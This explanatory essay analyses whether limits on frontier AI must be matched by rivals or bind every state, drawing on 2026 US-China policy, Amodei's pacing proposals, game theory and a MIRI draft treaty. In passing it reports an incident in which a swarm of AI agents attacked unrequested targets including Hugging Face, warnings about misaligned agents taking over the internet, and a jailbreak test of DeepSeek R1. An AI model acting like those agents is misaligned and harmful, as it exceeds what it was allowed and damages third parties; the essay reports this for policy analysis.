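# Reciprocity and universality as conditions for limiting AI capabilities

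## What reciprocity and universality require of a restriction on AI

A restriction on AI capabilities is a rule that limits how powerful developers may make their AI systems, or how fast they may increase that power. Whoever adopts one gives up some of the capability that rivals are competing for. So when scientists, companies or voters press a government to adopt a restriction, the government has to decide what it will do if a rival carries on without one. The answers often include one of two conditions. Reciprocity requires a named rival to match the restraint, while universality requires the rule to bind every state.

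A proposal to restrain AI can look to a rival country like a move in the race, as it did when the matter became urgent in the United States in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. President Donald Trump rejected the idea because he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) reported Johnson's remark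 alongside the opinion of Chinese experts that both the call for a slowdown and the refusal of one were ways of containing China.

### Two conditions that can come apart

Under reciprocity, a party restrains itself only while a named rival shows comparable restraint. Universality requires that a restriction bind every state, or every state able to do what it forbids. A deal in which the United States and China both capped the size of their training runs would be reciprocal but would not bind any other country. A treaty open to all can include nearly every state and still bind them unequally, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by letting five members keep nuclear weapons. States can also make their obligations under an open treaty reciprocal. Before ratifying the 1925 ban on gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any country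 broke it, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

"Comparable" restraint can mean different things when one country's best models are ahead of the other's. If both countries slow down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead, but if both stop at the same ceiling, the follower catches up. Both deals are reciprocal, but the two governments will prefer different ones. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States needs a threat, which he calls throttling, to bring about a mutual one.

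Universality is also ambiguous, because it could require agreement from every state or only from every state able to do what the rule forbids, and those can be very different lists. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Lamberth and Scharre find that past weapons agreements succeeded more easily when few states were necessary, and that it matters which states they are. A ban that nearly every country ratifies has hardly succeeded if the countries that make the weapon stay out. For AI, the length of the second list depends on what the rule covers. Lamberth and Scharre expect that numerous actors would have to agree because the technology is so widespread, but they were writing about AI in general and its military applications. Far fewer countries can train a frontier model.

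### Adopting a limit, complying with it and keeping it

Someone who says that a limit on AI "won't work without China" might mean that no government will adopt the limit alone. They might instead mean that a government that had signed up would start breaking the rule once China broke it, or that the limit would hold for a while and then give way. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

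AI companies have adopted safety commitments without waiting for rivals, but at least one has made keeping them depend on what rivals do. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the company has since begun working with them. This commitment opens the company to inspection but does not itself cap what it builds. OpenAI also wrote its safety framework on its own, but in 2025 it added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

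The historical evidence is also mixed. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Lamberth and Scharre draw on, found that when one side in a war violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. This finding concerns compliance among states at war, so it doesn't show whether a state would adopt a limit first in peacetime. CNAS points to agreements that worked for a time but collapsed once technology or politics changed, which can happen without any cheating.

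Lawyers have long used separate clauses for these purposes. A minimum participation clause delays a treaty's entry into force until a set number or list of states has joined. A general participation clause, found in older laws of war, made the rules apply only if every state in the war was a party, so a single non-party's entry into the war could stop them from applying, even if they had been in force for years.

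### Limits on capabilities and limits on uses

Governments can restrict what an AI system is able to do or what people may do with it, and they have found restrictions on use much easier to discuss. In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The two governments agreed to limit one use of AI while still competing over capability, so the agreement is weak evidence that either would accept a cap on how capable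 its models become.

Limits on capabilities come in several forms:

- A ceiling forbids systems beyond some level. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
- A speed limit leaves the level open and slows the climb. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams.
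- A limit on inputs works through compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The researchers behind Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved ones.

If a laboratory must hold back a finished model for six months of testing, the public has weaker AI in the meantime, but the laboratory can keep building. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count release delays as pacing. A delay does affect some rivals, however, because they rely on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires access to the stronger model.

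The distinction matters for reciprocity because a state can reverse most limits on uses more easily than limits on capabilities. A government that has kept AI out of its nuclear command still has the AI and can use it if a rival breaks the same promise. If a government has instead held its developers back for a year, it can lift the rule quickly but will still lack the progress they would have made. It might make up some of the difference quickly by copying whoever went ahead. Still, the risk of being left behind is a stronger objection to limits on capabilities than to most limits on uses, and a record of mutual restraint on uses does not answer it.

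### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Exploitation means gaining an advantage by continuing, openly or secretly, while another party holds back. How much weight the fear of exploitation deserves depends on what each side wants, and theorists of international relations use two simple games to distinguish the cases.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit, but then the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to desert is the worry that somebody else will. This is the assurance game, in which each side prefers to restrain itself if and only if it expects the other to do so. The worry can be enough to wreck the hunt. A hunter might suspect that a companion has misunderstood the plan or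 distrusts another hunter, and saying so aloud makes everyone more likely to leave.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. A government in this position would most like to keep building AI while its rival stops. Its second choice is for both to stop, its third is for both to race, and its last is to stop alone. Jervis writes that players in this game have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect.

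Proof that a rival has stopped has opposite effects in the two games. In an assurance game, a government that sees this proof will stop too, because only fear was keeping it from stopping. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the government learns that it is a good time to cheat, so it needs some further reason to hold back, such as a penalty or the loss of future cooperation. Repeated rounds can supply that reason. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that strategies of reciprocity can lead to cooperation when the parties meet repeatedly, and stresses that each must be able to tell cooperation from defection. But it is far from obvious that AI offers many rounds. A government that expects the first country to automate AI research to win outright has little reason to care about later rounds.

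The size of the loss matters in either game. Jervis argues that a state that can survive exploitation does not have to guess what the other will do, because it can wait and respond. His example is the dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to allow a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would be catastrophic. The American argument about pacing AI is similar. Amodei would limit any slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

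The AI powers' own statements are not enough to establish which game they are in. 80,000 Hours describes companies that might all agree a slowdown would be safer and still refuse to go first, since rivals would take their customers and investors. That reluctance is consistent with either game. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* calls a state trustworthy if its best reply to cooperation is to reciprocate. A government that promises to stop if its rival does is claiming to be trustworthy in this sense, but a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Jervis also points out that even a sincere government cannot bind its successors.

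People also misdescribe the game by leaving out one of its outcomes. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, then recommended building without mentioning that neither might. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, shows the same omission in arguments about AI. Whenever the supporter proposes that America and China slow down together, the opponent explains why America must not slow down alone.

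### Matched exchange and general good conduct

Robert Keohane, writing in the journal International Organization (1986), distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in diplomacy. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of items of equivalent value between specified partners. Diffuse reciprocity has a looser standard of equivalence, and the partners may be a whole group. It relies largely on norms of obligation, with a state behaving well in general and expecting decent treatment over time. Keohane thought that each kind had virtues and liabilities and that neither was a perfect formula for cooperation.

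Governments usually make limits on AI conditional on specific reciprocity, in which a particular rival must offer a definite return. As already described, this return is hard to measure, because two countries with unequal models and chip stocks have no agreed unit of restraint. Diffuse reciprocity avoids that measurement but leaves more room for free riders. Amodei's "race to the top" is closer to diffuse reciprocity. In his second essay, he argues that when one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers, other companies come under pressure to copy them, though no company has promised anything in return.

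Official language can blur the difference between diffuse reciprocity and a direct exchange of limits. Before the November summit, Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity", and he described a dialogue in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges may build the habits on which diffuse reciprocity depends, but they do not trade an American limit on capabilities for a Chinese one.

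### Who builds frontier AI, and who makes the chips

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

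The chip supply chain is narrower and more international. The American company Nvidia designs many of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss, as Mint explains. So while a rule on training might need only two governments at first, a rule on chips would need help from several that have no frontier developer.

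Officials, companies and researchers have proposed four different policies. Some would have a state limit its AI only if its rivals limit theirs. Others would bind the leading AI states now, currently the United States and China, and leave the rest until later. A third group argues that the rule must bind every state, because developers could move to any country that stayed out. A fourth argues that a government or company should adopt whatever limits it can tolerate now rather than wait for an agreement.

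## The view that a state should limit AI only if its rivals do

People who hold this view think a government should not limit its own AI developers until its main rival accepts a comparable limit. Many of them oppose regulation anyway, but some people who would welcome slower progress agree with them on this point. josefely (2026) wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* for readers who want a slowdown, and spent part of it arguing that a slowdown by one country alone would fail. The most detailed arguments come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with Chinese developers.

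### Why a lead might be worth protecting

The first argument for this view is military. In a September essay quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that the United States and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. He expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies are working to prevent, from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend). If those projects avoided those harms, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

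*2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, makes a longer version of this argument. Anthropic expects new capabilities to reach armed forces quickly. A government that controls a model could field its new skills in targeting or coordinating drones within weeks. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help, the Chinese state could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

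Supporters of this view also worry that a lost lead would be hard to regain. According to Anthropic, developers with more compute can run more experiments, so they find more algorithmic improvements that increase what each chip can do. This effect grows stronger as models do more of the research themselves. Anthropic uses the argument to explain how an American lead could last, but it would apply equally to a Chinese one. But it supports guarding the supply of chips better than it supports refusing a short delay, since a country that slows its developers for a few months still has its chips afterward.

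The last argument for this view is that a limit binds only those who obey it, so the lead passes to whoever is less careful. As evidence, Anthropic cites the fact that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of prompting a model around its safeguards). DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

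That is reasonable evidence about misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country would better control a model that acts on its own. The American record on such control is poor. The incident that alarmed Amodei most was at OpenAI, where a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

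Fist, Khan and colleagues share this worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. One of their five criteria for any intervention is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They would extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Anthropic adds that a close race would itself damage safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate.

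Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the military claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries might lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics and factory adoption. He thinks the important questions are whether one side has a particular capability that the other cannot counter, and whether that gap will last beyond the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a better model does not provide.

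He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei treats loss of control and military domination as alternatives in the quoted passage. Bauschard's warning about timing is harder to answer. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which raised the possibility that Beijing would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to human-level general AI. If so, a large American lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter.

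### American officials and the lead over China

American officials have asked China to match their limits and have also tied talks to the United States being ahead. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted they would be happening if China were that far ahead, according to *China Economy* (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported from the same interview that Bessent considered keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and did not want to stifle innovation.

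He held this view over the next month. At a White House briefing in late May, he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In June he said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

When Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump described the calls for his administration to step in as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026). Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

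The tone softened a little in October, when Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). The policy changed little. At the APEC summit on 19 November Trump opposed "globalist regulation", and when Bessent described that month's understanding with China on military decisions, he still insisted that American laboratories keep their lead.

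No American official offered in these statements to slow down if China did, as reciprocity would require. Trump and Bessent want the United States to stay ahead, and a matched limit might not keep it ahead, since a common ceiling would let China catch up. The administration also has not said what China would have to agree to, so it is misleading to describe it as waiting for China to agree.

### Beijing's objection to being held back

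Chinese officials and state media responded to Amodei's first essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together on AI. A senior security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Global Times was the harshest, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and "packed with containment provisions targeting China", KPBS reported. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the newspaper describing the proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance.

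A friendly reception was unlikely because, days earlier, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry.

Some Chinese suspicion of Anthropic predates the September essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) discusses a June report in which Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their successors. The Fudan researchers read the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. They noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing just days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

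The common summary of these reactions as a Chinese refusal to slow down is roughly right for the Global Times but too strong for the foreign ministry. Guo objected to the language of threat but did not say China would reject a matched limit. The Global Times was responding to a package in which American companies would slow a little while the United States continued to deny China advanced chips. Its hostility to that package is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits without the chip controls, because no American official has proposed such limits.

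Amodei's wording may have made cooperation with China less likely. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating with it against a common threat, though he admits that the study did not cover leaders. He would instead stress what both countries stand to lose, as he believes Soviet and American negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

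### Amodei's mixed position

Amodei shares the administration's fear of a Chinese lead, but he would use part of the American lead to allow more time for safety work. His September plan has three steps, and China's conduct plays a different role in each.

The first step is to give outside evaluators access to frontier AI companies. Anthropic has already promised this on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether the company followed the training and safety practices it claimed to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Without some such check on compliance, neither a rival company nor a foreign government could trust a promise to slow down.

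In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The democracies could slow down without any promise from China, but he argues that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

The third step is an agreement with China. Kumari reports a test that Amodei would apply to any such agreement. Either it must have strong verification, or it must be limited enough that a violation would not give the cheater an existential military advantage. An agreement of the second kind needs less trust, for the reason Jervis gave about states that can survive exploitation. The possible agreements run roughly from easy to hard:

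- The narrowest would prohibit certain dangerous uses, such as AI assistance with biological weapons.
- Governments could then require developers to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.
- They could also set up a global standards body.
- A harder agreement would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models.
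- Hardest of all would be a broad limit on the overall rate of progress, where Amodei thinks the incentive to defect could be enormous.

The plan may not provide enough time. In the September essay, Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But in the November essay, he estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the democracies may slow down only by the length of their lead, they cannot gain two years and might not gain even one. Getting the rest of that time would require an agreement with China or a longer lead.

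He hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling, closing off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. The Indian Express reports his view that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. But he also warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet. By his own dates, that danger could arrive years before the stronger bargaining position. The measures meant to widen the lead are also the ones that the Global Times called containment, so pursuing them could make the third step harder to reach.

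A partial answer is that the lead can be useful before it reaches its full length, and a narrow agreement on biological weapons need not wait for it at all. Anthropic thinks prompt action on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would roughly cover the extra time Amodei wants. But Anthropic is an interested party, and its forecast depends on the American government adopting and enforcing the controls.

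The November essay turned the second step into a proposal for American law. Developers would assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, and the government could block models it judged unsafe, as Common Dreams reported. Amodei compares the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would slow the loop in which models build their successors and give people time to study each new model before using it to build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

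A law of this kind would be unilateral restraint by the United States, justified by its lead, and would not require China to commit first. Amodei therefore does not hold the reciprocity view in its strict form. Freedom Bunker objected sarcastically that China would surely adopt a speed limit too. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

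Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His November essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what China does. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, a question that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put to him. If Amodei would still say no, his opposition to a pause does not depend on China.

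It is worth asking anyone who cites China as a reason not to act whether Chinese participation would change their mind. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked the November proposals because he distrusts the officials who would control the kill switch and expects large laboratories to write the rules for their own benefit, so Chinese participation would not satisfy him. Trump also favours minimal regulation for reasons besides China, so a Chinese offer might remove his best-known objection without changing his policy.

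### Conditions between companies

Companies face a similar choice, but their leads over one another are shorter. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also held back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars it for 14 days from helping with research on future models, except for safety work.

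Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. So a company can adopt a limit while its rivals keep releasing models, at least when the limit lasts only weeks. The delay does not show whether a company would keep a limit that made it lose the lead.

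The clause about competitors that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025 makes keeping its limits conditional on rivals being careful. A careless release by a competitor could trigger the clause even if OpenAI remained well ahead, while a competitor with excellent safeguards could overtake OpenAI without triggering it. Amodei's limit on pacing depends instead on how close the Chinese projects are, however safe their models may be.

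The two conditions would therefore allow limits to be loosened in different circumstances. Under OpenAI's, standards could decline across the industry, because one company's lapse becomes a reason for another's. OpenAI says only that it might relax its requirements, however, not that it will. Under Amodei's, limits would remain after a rival's careless release but would end as the gap with China narrowed, even if China's developers were behaving well.

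Companies can also match each other's commitments to stricter oversight. Alberto reports that soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would accept them too. Anthropic's commitment had not been conditional on OpenAI's. Compliance has been partial. According to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

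### A veto or an opening offer

The main objection to the reciprocity view is that two governments can both hold it sincerely and never limit AI. If the United States will act only after China, and China only after the United States, each has a veto over the other's policy. Each can say it would agree to a limit and cite the other's continued work as its reason for not adopting one.

This deadlock would not end even if both governments acted at the same time, because they want different things. American officials want to keep the lead, while Salib expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. No limit on overall capability can satisfy both demands for long. This helps explain why Amodei would begin with narrow agreements. A ban on AI assistance with biological weapons would not change which country leads, so neither would have to give up its position to sign.

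Defenders of the view answer that a condition can start a negotiation. A government that says "we will stop if you stop" tells its rival how to get something it may want. If it stopped unconditionally, it would have nothing left to trade. Amodei made a version of this argument in June. According to ThePrint, he said that once its lead was secure, the United States could show more willingness to accept guardrails, such as an agreement not to develop biological weapons, and that China might then be willing to do the same.

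I find this reply persuasive about offers, but a condition becomes an offer only when somebody states the terms.

The other government has to know which limit its rival is proposing, what would count as matching it, and how each side would check compliance. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published such terms for a limit on capabilities. The protocol that Bessent described in May was meant to keep models away from non-state actors and would not have slowed either country's developers.

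Some of the preparation could begin before either government is ready to make an offer. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, and to keep diplomatic options open in case automated AI research becomes dangerous. The United States could take both steps without waiting for China to move first or giving up any of its lead.

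If Bessent is right that China negotiates because the United States is ahead, the best time for an American offer is while the lead is large. But a government that has a large lead and believes the winner takes everything has little reason to trade any of that lead away. If the lead shrinks, the United States may become more interested in a mutual limit, but by Bessent's reasoning China would then be less interested in talking.

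## The view that the leading AI states must be bound, and the view that every state must be

If the United States and China accepted the same limit on AI, each would have the reciprocity it asks for, but some 190 other states would still be free to exceed the limit. People who want an international agreement disagree about how much that matters. Some think the two countries with the leading developers could bind themselves first, along with the few places that make advanced chips, and keep other states from catching up. Others expect that AI development beyond the limit would continue in states that hadn't agreed to it, or object that the rest of the world would have no say in the limit.

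### Starting with two countries and the chip supply

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips from a narrow supply chain, so the governments along that chain could together decide who gets them. They could leave a state that stayed out of the agreement with few chips to train on.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) because of the risk that it would kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to restrain others, the next closest developer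 would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues regard the participation of the United States and China as essential, so a minimum participation clause for their treaty would have to name only those two. The two countries would also run the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, appoint the head of a technical body, and act only by consensus. The Council could admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development. But Scher and colleagues want to keep it small, because a treaty is easier to adapt as the technology changes when only a few parties decide on amendments.

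The MIRI researchers expect nearly every other country to follow the two leaders into an agreement. Some would join because they had come to fear superintelligence, and others in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Sanctions could persuade reluctant countries. The researchers admit that this forecast depends on the two leaders becoming much more worried about superintelligence than they are now.

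A rule that every state must be bound is hard to apply to Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province, so it could not easily sign a treaty that China had signed. Scher and colleagues point to how Taiwan already handles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

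China's position in the chip supply is a bigger difficulty. The plan needs the United States and China to control exports together, but China is currently the main target of US export controls. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

### What the draft would forbid

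The MIRI draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. It sets these thresholds:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval.
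- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Nobody may put more than 10²³ FLOP into further training of a model that already exists.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are above the ceiling, so developers could keep using these models but could not train similar ones. The United States would also lose its lead under a common ceiling. The MIRI researchers count this among the drawbacks of their plan, and it may be a bigger obstacle in Washington than any question about who else joins.

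A second rule would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Even at their theoretical top speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run.

But a limit on compute does not stop progress by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed falls to a third every year. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. They therefore also propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical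 body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

An earlier proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and would have all members revise the threshold. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, the members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. On the trend MIRI cites, a threshold would be three times too high by the next annual meeting. MIRI's procedure is much faster, but it gives only two countries a vote.

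### Outsiders and states that leave

Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would refuse to sell outsiders the chips or the equipment to make them. If an outsider began a dangerous project, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

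So the limit would apply to every state, including those that had never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, but they reject universality as a condition for starting one. A government outside the coalition may find this worse than a deal that did not cover it.

The draft makes leaving nearly as hard as staying out. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give twelve months' notice. Several arms treaties use the same formula for the grounds of withdrawal. During the notice period, the member would hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it worked towards superintelligence. The MIRI researchers say these demands go beyond what they readily find in past treaties. They also mention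 a stronger option that their draft leaves out, in which American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's clusters so that either country could permanently shut down the other's.

In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice. He imagines China and the members of NATO signing a limit on training compute, and a country outside the agreement then buying enough chips to train at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could be free to act before the outsider caught up.

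MIRI's one-year notice period protects the remaining members from a state that withdraws. Finke's four-month period protects members from a country that never joined, and he would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. By his reasoning, an agreement that leaves out a capable state has to be easier for its members to quit. This is an argument for wide membership that doesn't depend on fairness.

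### Deciding when the limit should end

Most people who propose a limit on AI want it to end eventually, but past treaties offer little guidance on how. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. Their rules on ending mainly cover members that want to leave early.

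Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest several conditions that might have to hold before the Council lifts their limit. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and experts would need to agree that the methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades.

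Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. "Accuracy" is whether meeting a condition would show that the danger had really fallen, even if companies tried to meet it only on paper. "Sovereignty" is how much freedom the condition leaves a government that changes its mind. "Verifiability" is whether everyone could tell that it had been met, and "precedent" is whether earlier treaties had used it successfully. He ranks the criteria in that order of importance, assuming that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, that both fear AI roughly as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that both expect large economic gains from it.

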